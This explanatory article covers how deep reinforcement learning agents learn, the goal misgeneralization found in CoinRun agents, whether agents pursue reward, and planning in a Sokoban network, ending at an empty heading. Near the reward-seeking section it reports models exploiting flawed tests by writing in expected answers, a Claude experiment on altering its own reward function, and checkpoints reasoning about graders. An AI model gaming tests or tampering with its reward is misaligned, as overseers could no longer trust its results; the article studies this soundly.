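# What deep reinforcement learning agents learn during training and at test time

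## The parts of a deep reinforcement learning agent and what one update changes

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment (a game, a workshop, a conversation) responds with a new situation, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy, which is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, is a neural network. Policy gradients, one branch of these methods, underlie both superhuman game play and the training that aligns language models with what people want, as Osband notes in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026).

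People use "learning" to describe two different processes in a deep reinforcement learning agent. During training, a separate program changes the numbers inside the agent's network. During use, those numbers usually stay the same, but the agent's behaviour may still change from one minute to the next. To distinguish the two processes, we need to be clear about what the agent consists of.

### The parts

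In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on seven games for the Atari 2600 console. The network's input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Two layers of filters (16 filters, then 32) process the images, and a layer of 256 units combines the results. The last layer has one output for each action the game allows (4 to 18, depending on the game). The researchers chose this layout, called the *architecture*, before training began and kept it for all seven games.

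The *weights*, also known as parameters, are numbers that set the strength of the connections in the layout, one for each connection. The layer sizes give roughly 680,000 weights, which start at random values. The layout is nearly the same for every game, so the difference between a good Pong player and a good Breakout player must be in the weights.

Other numbers last only for an episode, one complete run of a task such as a game. A recurrent network carries a *hidden state* from each step to the next. The Atari network has no hidden state, and a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so the researchers supplied a short history of screens as input. A language model's *context*, the text so far, serves the same purpose. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses z for the agent's internal state and θ for the weights. At every step, a fixed function computes the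 next z from the old z, the action and the new observation, while a learning algorithm revises θ on a slower time scale. A new episode typically resets z but not θ.

The *training program* is ordinary software that people write by hand. It runs the agent, stores what happened and computes new weights. The *environment* in this case is a console emulator, which takes an action and returns the next screen and the change in the score. Whether the reward comes from the environment or from inside the agent is partly a matter of convention. Murphy's textbook has the environment send it in one definition and draws it inside the agent in a diagram a few pages earlier. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. They then tested the networks on the games' real scores.

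| Part | In the Atari player | During training | In use, with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two filter layers, 256 units, one output per action | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights | About 680,000 numbers | Change at every update | Fixed |
| Hidden state or context | The last four screens | Changes at every step | Changes at every step |
| Training program | Code for deep Q-learning | Runs | Does not run |
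| Environment | Console emulator | Supplies screens and reward | Supplies screens; the score matters only to observers |

### The training loop

Training repeats one cycle a great many times. The agent acts for a while, and the training program records the network's input, the action and the reward that followed at each step. The program then scores the actions and uses the scores to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the training objective. It changes every weight slightly in its given direction, and the agent uses the new weights in the next cycle.

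Scoring an action means counting what came later too, because a good move may pay off only after a long delay. The usual measure is the return, the sum of the rewards from that moment on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

In the textbook's example, γ is 0.99, so a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Faster routes to the same reward therefore score slightly higher.

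How often the weights change depends on the method. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes REINFORCE, one of the earliest policy-gradient algorithms, as updating them after each episode. The Atari program updated them at every step the agent took, using 32 recorded steps drawn at random from a store of the most recent million frames. Training ran for ten million frames. To make the agent explore, the program chose every action at random at the start, then reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

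The store of old experience reduces a problem specific to reinforcement learning, which is that the current weights determine what data the agent collects next. Mnih and colleagues point out that if the highest-valued move is left, the samples come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if it then switches to right, the samples shift too. Drawing at random from a long history smooths out these shifts. The network still learns from situations that its own earlier versions got into, so its weights depend on that history.

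### The policy-gradient rule

A policy network puts out one number per action, a logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the sum. The agent draws its action from those probabilities. The update is then

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log π(action taken | situation)

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The advantage says how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. If it is negative, the step goes the other way.

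Suppose an agent has two actions with logits 0 and 0, so each has probability 0.50. If the logits themselves are the trainable numbers, Osband gives the gradient for each as 1 for the chosen action or 0 for the other, minus that action's current probability. The gradient is therefore 0.5 for the chosen action and −0.5 for the other. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an advantage of 1, the logits become 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of the chosen action rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. An advantage of −1 would instead have lowered it to about 0.38. After the first increase, a second update with the same action and an advantage of 1 would raise the probability from 0.62 to about 0.71. This gain is smaller because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more likely.

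The learning rate of 0.5 is only for illustration. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a rate of 1 in its example and warns that this is far too large for practical use. Each update relies on a noisy sample, and the improvement comes from averaging over many episodes. In a real network, the logits are outputs computed from trainable weights, so the training program calculates how each weight contributed to the logits and adjusts all the weights.

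The rule follows from the objective, which is the expected return over all possible runs. The gradient of this objective equals the average, over sampled runs, of the return times the gradient of the run's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum of terms for the starting situation, each response of the environment, and each choice of the policy. Only the policy's terms contain the weights, so the others drop out of the gradient. The training program can therefore improve the policy using only samples of play, without any description of how the environment works.

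The simplest form of the rule uses the return in place of the advantage. This works badly when all returns are positive, because the update then pushes up the probability of every action the agent tries. Subtracting a baseline from the return fixes this. If two actions lead to returns of 10 and 12 and the baseline is 11, the first gets −1 and the second +1. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because the action probabilities always sum to one, but it does reduce the noise. The baseline is usually a learned estimate of the situation's value, though some methods for language models use the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

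Many later systems use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of play. PPO uses clipping to keep the new policy close to the old one that generated the batch. Once an action's probability has moved beyond a set band in the direction given by the sign of the advantage, that sample no longer contributes to the gradient. In the example, the probability grew by a factor of about 1.24, so with a band of 20 per cent, a further step on the same sample would have no effect.

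The update rule makes the actions taken more likely in the situations where they occurred, in proportion to a score, without identifying why they worked. It does not directly reinforce an action that the policy never samples, however good that action might be. Osband finds a related bias in the policy gradient, which in effect weights each case by the policy's current chance of getting it right, whereas training on labelled examples weights every case equally. A prompt that the policy answers correctly 99 times in 100 thus receives about twice the weight of one that it answers correctly half the time, so the rule tends to strengthen first what the network can already do. To test a correction, Osband made recognising handwritten digits a reinforcement problem, in which the network was rewarded for a right guess but never shown the true label. A modified rule that favours rare successes and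 damps rare failures closed about half the gap to training with labels.

### The Q-learning rule

Q-learning adjusts forecasts. For a situation s and an action a, the number Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward still to come if the agent takes a now and the best available actions afterwards. The policy is then simply to take the action with the highest estimate, apart from the occasional random move for exploration. After each step, the update is

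new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + step size × [r + γ × best next Q − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the highest estimated value in the next situation is 3 and the step size is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is 1.7 above the estimate. The rule adds a tenth of that gap to the estimate, making it 2.17. The 3 is also an estimate, so the method learns estimates partly from other estimates.

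Murphy's textbook uses the example of a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 1. All the estimates start at zero. After the first episode, the estimate for moving forward is 1 in the last cell and still zero in the others. After the second, it is 0.9 in the middle cell, and after the third, it is 0.81 in the first cell. The effect of the reward spreads back from the goal one cell per episode, and each table entry changes only when the agent passes through its cell.

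A table won't work for Atari because there are far too many possible screens to list. Instead, a network computes all the estimates from one set of weights, and the training program changes those weights to reduce the squared gap between target and estimate. Because the weights are shared, correcting the same error of 1.7 also changes other estimates. In a toy network with two weights, 1 and 2, situation A has features 0.8 and 0.6, and situation B has features 1 and 0. Each situation's value is the sum of weight times feature, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. An error of 1.7 at A, with a step size of 0.1, moves the weights to 1.136 and 2.102. This raises A to 2.17, as in the table, but it also raises B to 1.136, even though the agent never visited B.

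This spillover is large in real networks. Tang and Berseth (2024) call it churn in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. As in the toy case, they find that the change at an unvisited situation is, to a first approximation, the error times the overlap between its gradient and that of the updated situation. They cite Schaul and colleagues (2022), who found that a single ordinary update in a common variant of the Atari method changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of the stored situations. Tang and Berseth treat churn mainly as a nuisance, because altered values feed into the next targets and the errors can compound. Agents trained with their method for damping churn learned better across a range of tasks. But the network also needs updates at one screen to affect others. Otherwise its outputs would be useless for new screens, and nearly all screens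 in Atari are new.

With a table, Q-learning provably reaches the right values if the agent keeps visiting every pair of situation and action and the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. This guarantee does not hold with a network, where the estimates can diverge because each update also shifts the targets.

Agents often use the two rules together. In an actor-critic method, a policy (the actor) chooses actions, and a value estimate (the critic) supplies the advantage. In the example above, if the critic had estimated values of 2 for the present situation and 3 for the next, the advantage of the action taken would be the same error of 1.7.

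### What an update leaves alone

Under both rules, the training program changes the weights. It computes a gradient from the network's outputs and writes the new weights into memory. The agent has no action for altering a weight unless someone builds one. An update also leaves the network's layout and the code that runs it unchanged. The Atari network, for example, had 16 filters in its first layer before training and still had 16 after ten million frames. As the agent went from random to expert play, the program changed only the values of its 680,000 weights.

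The reward is also outside the network. The Atari network's only input is four screens, and the training program uses the reward as part of the target. Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* argues that the model never receives anything: it acts, a reward function then scores the episodes, and gradient descent changes the parameters so that the better actions become more likely. Ringer prefers to compare this to breeding from the dogs that sit, rather than to the common picture of a dog that sits because it expects a biscuit. The breeding comparison correctly places the reward outside the model, but it makes training sound less directed than it is, because a gradient step changes one network in a calculated direction, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear by chance.

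Ringer also concludes, too quickly, that whatever goal a network learns will be something other than getting more reward, because the network never receives the reward as an input. A Q-network doesn't receive it either, but its outputs are predictions of future reward, so its weights clearly hold a lot of information about reward. A language model may have learned what reward is from its earlier training text. Whether a trained network pursues reward depends on what its weights compute, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. The diagram does show that, in the standard set-up, the network is not given the reward for its latest action while it is acting. Designers can add the reward as an extra input, and agents built to adapt during use often have it.

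### Frozen weights, and what can still change

Choosing an action takes a forward pass, one run of the calculation from input to output. Changing the weights usually takes a backward pass as well. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) notes that this takes a lot of memory and computation for a large network. Freezing a network means stopping the updates but still running forward passes. Most agents are frozen at test time, which means any evaluation or deployment after training.

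A frozen network is a fixed function, but it can still give different outputs for different inputs. The toy network above, frozen at 1.136 and 2.102, always values situation A at 2.17 and situation B at 1.136. Similarly, when a frozen Atari player dodges left from one missile and right from another, it is reacting, using skill that was already in its weights. Even two different actions on the same screen are little evidence of learning, because many policies choose actions at random according to the probabilities they output.

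An agent with frozen weights can still improve with practice. If its input includes a record of earlier attempts, or its hidden state carries one, the same weights can produce better choices on the tenth attempt than on the first. Moeini and colleagues use the term "in-context improvement" for this rise in performance as information about the task accumulates in the context. Erasing the record is a simple way to check whether the progress was stored there or in the weights. If it was in the context or hidden state, the agent returns to its starting performance, whereas an agent whose weights had changed would keep at least part of the gain. A memory file kept by a surrounding program also counts as context, since a frozen network receives its contents only as input.

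Search can also change how a program plays. Before each move, the program can try possible continuations, use the network to judge them, and pick the move that comes out best. With more time to search, it may well find a different and stronger move using the same weights, but it keeps none of the calculation for the next game.

Finally, the weights themselves can change if someone leaves the training program running or restarts it for the task at hand, which is called test-time training. It uses the same kind of gradient update as the original training, so it also affects the agent's behavior in situations that weren't part of the new task. Resetting the hidden state doesn't undo these changes. Undoing them requires a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved beforehand.

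## The CoinRun agent: what reward taught a network without memory

CoinRun is a video game in which a figure runs and jumps through a level from left to right, dodging buzzsaws, enemies and lava, to collect a coin at the end. A program generates each level at random, so a player can't succeed by memorising one route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game well and then moved the coin. The agent still played well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

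### Moving the coin

The agent's network is feedforward, so it has no hidden state, and its input is a single screen, whereas the Atari player saw the last four. A stack of image filters feeds two outputs, an actor and a critic. Langosco and colleagues trained the weights with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

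For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the figure could reach. They call the result *goal misgeneralization*, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for. Falling into the lava because the level looked unfamiliar would instead be a capability failure. The reward was for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted, and the agent scored poorly on it, so the problem was not a badly chosen reward.

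Even an agent that ignores the coin will collect it often, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on the same number of levels and steps got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. The remainder includes any levels in which it died or got stuck. A baseline agent, included to show how many coins a player picks up in passing, got 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better simply because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often their agent would have hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

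They then trained more agents, and those trained with randomly placed coins in 2 per cent of the levels ran past the coin far less often. Larger shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but scattered the training coins over the last fifth of each level. The resulting agent collected coins placed anywhere.

### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

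In the original training levels, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right take the same path and earn the same 10 points at the same moment. The policy-gradient rule uses only the screens, actions and rewards, which are identical in the two cases. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the 100,000 levels varied a great deal in their platforms and enemies but all had the coin at the end.

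Going right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in training, so reward alone doesn't explain why the network settled on going right. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever stand-in for the goal is simpler to compute or gives more frequent guidance. A more specific reason may be the game's camera, which shows only the part of the level around the figure. For most of an episode no coin is in view, and the agent has to keep going right to earn the reward. Training therefore strengthened rightward moves on many screens with no coin, and by the time a coin appeared, that habit was enough to reach it.

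Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the problem mathematically. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can be perfect at the stand-in goal and still fall well short on the true one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the stand-in everywhere does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. Real training stops some distance ε short of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. This could happen, for example, if 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2 per cent of the optimum. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which policy training finds depends on the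 network and the training method.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough to change what the network learned, even though the reward at stake was small. If a policy that only runs right misses 41 per cent of moved coins, it loses about 0.8 per cent of its average reward across all levels. The share of levels needed varies between games. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training kept producing the wrong behaviour until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while in the other about 1 per cent was enough.

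They also tested a remedy, choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and what the agent achieves. An agent that runs to the usual corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the training program keeps returning to those levels. In the maze game, every regret-based method they tried worked when 1 per cent of levels had the cheese outside the usual corner. The approach needs a correct reward on the unusual levels, a way to find them, and a good estimate of the best possible return. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method relied on poor estimates and did worse than ordinary training.

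None of this helps an agent whose weights are frozen. The CoinRun agent has no input for reward, and it keeps no record of a missed coin once the coin has left the screen, so it makes the error as often after a thousand failures as before. Further training can correct the error. In the 2023 replication, an agent that kept learning on the test levels, without any reward information from them, learned to go for the coin.

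### Running right or running to the wall

The network may have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end, since both fit its behaviour. To test which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time.

The critic had instead learned to associate reward with the wall. Its estimates peaked when the figure was touching the wall, then fell as the figure moved beyond it. Across 950 images, estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the actor and critic, two outputs of one network that share most of their filters, had learned different proxies for the same reward. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would come, and a nearby wall was a reliable sign, whereas the actor only had to produce the right button presses.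 At test time only the actor chooses the moves, so the critic's estimates don't affect play.

The same researchers found other agents that pursued a stand-in for the rewarded goal. One agent earned reward for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

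To test whether an agent can be said to have a goal, Langosco and colleagues ask whether its path is better predicted by assuming that it seeks some goal or that it follows a fixed table of reactions. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-seeking when its path went reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when its path mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger games, so in CoinRun the word "goal" describes how the agent behaves and doesn't establish that the network contains a representation of a goal.

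### What researchers found inside the networks

A year before the moved-coin experiment, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the inside of another CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained it for about 2 billion steps on a slightly different version of the game, which paints the character's speed into a corner of the screen so that a single image shows how it is moving. The coin was the only source of reward, so the critic in effect estimated the chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for the time it would take.

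They used attribution, a technique that measures how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers an output. In the third of five filter layers, they found groups of filters that responded to buzzsaws, enemies, coins and walls. The critic's estimate could change suddenly when these filters misidentified something. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, registered as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. Another time, the crouching figure registered as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent.

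To check these findings, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights by hand so that the network would no longer respond to a given hazard. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
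| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit left the agent's other skills intact, which is good evidence that the filters did what the researchers thought. But the edited agent hit far fewer buzzsaws than an agent facing invisible ones, so the edit was incomplete and the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

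The original network failed about one level in 200, often because it had no memory. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the figure was in mid-air. The network could not account for the buzzsaw while it was hidden, and by the time it reappeared, the figure could not avoid it.

The coin filters seem to conflict with the moved-coin experiment, in which the coin made no difference to the critic. Differences between the networks and versions of the game are probably not the main explanation, because the network from the 2020 study also ran past any coin that wasn't in its way when members of Langosco's team tested it on levels with moved coins. Attribution on ordinary levels can show that a coin beside the end wall raises the critic's estimate, but not how a coin elsewhere would affect it, because ordinary levels have no such coins. A filter that detects coins also doesn't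 have to be connected to actions that lead towards them.

How much a network learns about objects seems to depend on how varied its training levels are. Hilton and colleagues trained some networks on only 100 levels. These networks completed nearly all of their training levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones, and one appeared to have memorised how many steps remained until the end. Networks trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99 per cent of new levels. Two researchers also judged whether the filters found in the networks made sense, and on average accepted 20 per cent in those trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in those trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues regard the link between variety and readable filters as unproven.

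Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, went further and redirected an agent. They used a maze network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them and often headed for the corner in the rest.

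Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner in 82.4 per cent of mazes. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path, so cheese that looked close on the screen attracted the agent even when the walls made the route long. Because the network went to the cheese in some situations and to the corner in others, "it wants the corner" is too simple a description of it.

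About halfway through the network, a layer produces 32,768 activations, the intermediate numbers that a network recomputes for each input. They form 128 grids of 16 by 16, and in 11 of them the high values followed the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in those 11 grids with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 grids therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

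The researchers then set a single activation to 5.5, at a spot on one grid that matched an empty part of the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit changed no weights, and its effect lasted only while the researchers kept applying it. It gave them partial control over where the agent went, and less control for places far from the usual route to the top right. In small mazes with no cheese, the network gave an average probability of about 0.65 to each step towards the chosen spot after an edit to one grid, and about 0.70 after edits to all 11. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find.

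Some policies are easier to inspect. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers trained a small decision tree as the policy for a game with a goal square and lava. They could tell from the tree alone that it had learned a solution for one fixed layout. The agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava, so this was closer to a failure of capability than to the CoinRun agent's failure. Training on randomised layouts fixed the problem.

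### Goals from earlier stages of training

The CoinRun agent had one task throughout training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when the task changes partway through training. They trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Most then trained on a second object. At test time, each agent ran 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects.

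The reward had never involved a choice between two goals, so the agents' choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The difference between two objects' scores set the probability that the agent would choose one over the other. A difference of 1 gave the higher-scoring object a 73 per cent chance. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of these pairs.

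The agents also kept some preference for the first object's features after training on the second, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects did share a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and the agents developed less preference for the new feature. An agent that already heads for red things will reach a red ring without learning much about rings. With shared features, reversing the order of the two training stages could change the final preferences considerably. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did, but the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had followed colour. Which feature a network learns to prefer evidently depends on details of the network and the images.

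Brown and Young could predict much of this without looking inside the agents. They simulated training by applying the same kind of gradient updates to a few numbers that represented how strongly each feature attracted the agent. The results matched the real agents' choices well. So far the method covers only simple mazes.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that a successful reinforcement learning agent does not necessarily want reward, even though textbooks often describe the training as teaching an agent to maximise it. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the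 action, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm. Thoughts about the button did not lead to the action, so training gives the robot no particular reason to press the button itself. Turner later revised the wording about strengthening computations, because updates can also build new ones, and limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward selects equally for anything that always comes with reward, so it need not produce agents that aim at reward. In CoinRun, training favoured agents that ran right just as strongly as agents that got the coin, and the network learned to run right. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that an agent must pursue whatever its training rewarded.

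But it doesn't test Turner's larger claim. In CoinRun, the agent gets the reward exactly when it gets the coin, in both training and the test, so even if an agent chased every coin, we couldn't tell whether it was after coins or reward. A proper test would have to offer a coin without a reward in one place and a reward without a coin in another. This network could not have told coins from reward anyway, so its failure is weak evidence about agents that receive reward as an input and remember past attempts.

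One reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* concerns this difference. Suppose a network with no inputs chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward during training. The network learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left if someone freezes its weights and swaps the levers. A recurrent network that sees a record of its past rewards, and trains with the same rule while the levers swap from time to time, learns to change levers after a few pulls without reward, even with its weights frozen. The update rule contains no plan for getting reward, but it has produced a network that uses reward to decide what to do next. Some networks trained in a similar way also learn to plan several moves ahead.

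Turner's argument is therefore insufficient wherever it relies on the update rule alone. The lever example still doesn't show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the recurrent network's task is to get reward, and it never has to choose between the two.

Another reply is that researchers keep the algorithms that produce high scores and drop the rest, so the field as a whole pushes towards systems that maximise reward, even if no single update does. On this view, a stronger method such as Dreamer, which trains an agent using a learned model of its environment, might have produced an agent better at finding cheese than the maze agent. That is a reasonable guess about skill, but researchers can select only for what they measure. As long as every level they score has the coin at the end, an algorithm that produces agents that excel at running right will look as good as one that produces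 agents that seek the coin. Moving the coins helped because it made this difference show up in the score.

The argument changes for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, Turner withdraws the claim that thoughts about reward would be absent early in training, and considers reward-seeking more likely than Turner did in 2022. The essay still distinguishes reward-seeking from the more common behavior of exploiting a flawed test, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers nudged the model Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

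Newer evidence is harder to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without any special prompting. Such a model has a representation of the grading process, which the CoinRun network had no way to acquire, but it does not necessarily aim at the grade. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting a higher reward, it may be using the word loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both tries to influence the reward signal itself and chooses reward over completing the task in more than 70 per cent of clear choices between the two.

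## The Sokoban agent: planning learned inside a fixed network

Unlike the CoinRun network, a recurrent network can keep a partly finished calculation in its hidden state and continue it at the next step. Researchers examined a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and found that it plans routes many moves ahead. It learned to do this from reward alone and still does it when its weights are frozen.

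### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target square. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box pushed into a narrow passage may cut off the rest of the level. One careless move can therefore make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used an actor-critic method to train a network on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The researchers gave the agent no model of the game's rules and no program for trying out moves, which is what "model-free" means in their title. After a billion steps,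 the agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. Of two other networks with planning built into their layout, one that simulates possible futures solved 84 per cent, and one shaped like a search tree solved 57 per cent.

The network's hidden state has the same shape as the board. Each of three recurrent layers keeps two sets of 32 grids, and every grid has one number for each square. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times with the same weights, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom one, for a total of nine layers of calculation. Within one layer, a number mostly affects only neighbouring squares, so repeating the layers lets information travel further across the board. The network keeps its hidden state from one move to the next.

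### Waiting before the first move

A planner should do better with more time, so Guez and colleagues made the trained agent wait at the start of each level. For up to ten steps, its actions had no effect and the network kept receiving the same screen. They used "medium" levels, each of which a smaller trained network had failed ten times. Waiting improved the agent's results by about 5 per cent. Neither the weights nor the screen had changed, so the gain must have come from calculation in the hidden state. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped hidden state did not improve, so memory alone was not enough.

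Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent with 1.29 million weights for 2 billion steps. Six waiting steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, and waits of more than 16 steps helped slightly less. On the levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. That move earns a point at once but can block the other boxes.

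The researchers also ran the waiting test at different stages of training. Most of the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps, less than 4 per cent of training, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect the agent was getting better at taking time without being forced to.

The trained agent sometimes takes extra time of its own accord by walking in a loop without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game. Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, and making the agent wait for six steps removed about three quarters of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent or more of levels. They also retrained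 the network with an extra action for standing still. The smaller the penalty for this action, the more often the agent used it instead of walking in loops. Some loops are probably accidents, but most seem to give the agent time to plan. The agent loses far fewer points by taking a few extra steps than the 10 it forgoes on a blocked level, so it can learn to delay from reward alone.

### Reading the plan

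In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look inside a similar agent. A linear probe is a small classifier, trained separately from the network, that predicts a label from some of the network's internal numbers. Here each probe took the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square and predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, with "never" as a fifth possible answer. For each answer, the probe multiplies the network's 32 numbers by 32 of its own and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. With only 160 numbers of its own, the probe has little capacity to work out a route by itself.

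The researchers scored the probes by F1, which reaches 1 only if a probe finds every case of a label and has no false positives. In the middle layer, F1 was above 0.91 for all four directions. A probe that instead read the three-by-three patch of the screen around the square scored about 0.4. The network had therefore gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the square. Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe to predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

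The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several routes grow at once over successive passes through the layers, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. Over the next few passes, they shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows only sometimes changed.

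These examples were hand-picked, but the same study also measured how the growth of a plan affects play. It used levels with a trap at the mouth of a corridor, where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target seals off another box at the far end. If the plan grows backwards from the far end a few squares at a time, the agent should need to wait longer when the corridor is longer, and it did. Without waiting, it solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor, but it needed three waiting steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor.

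### Editing the plan

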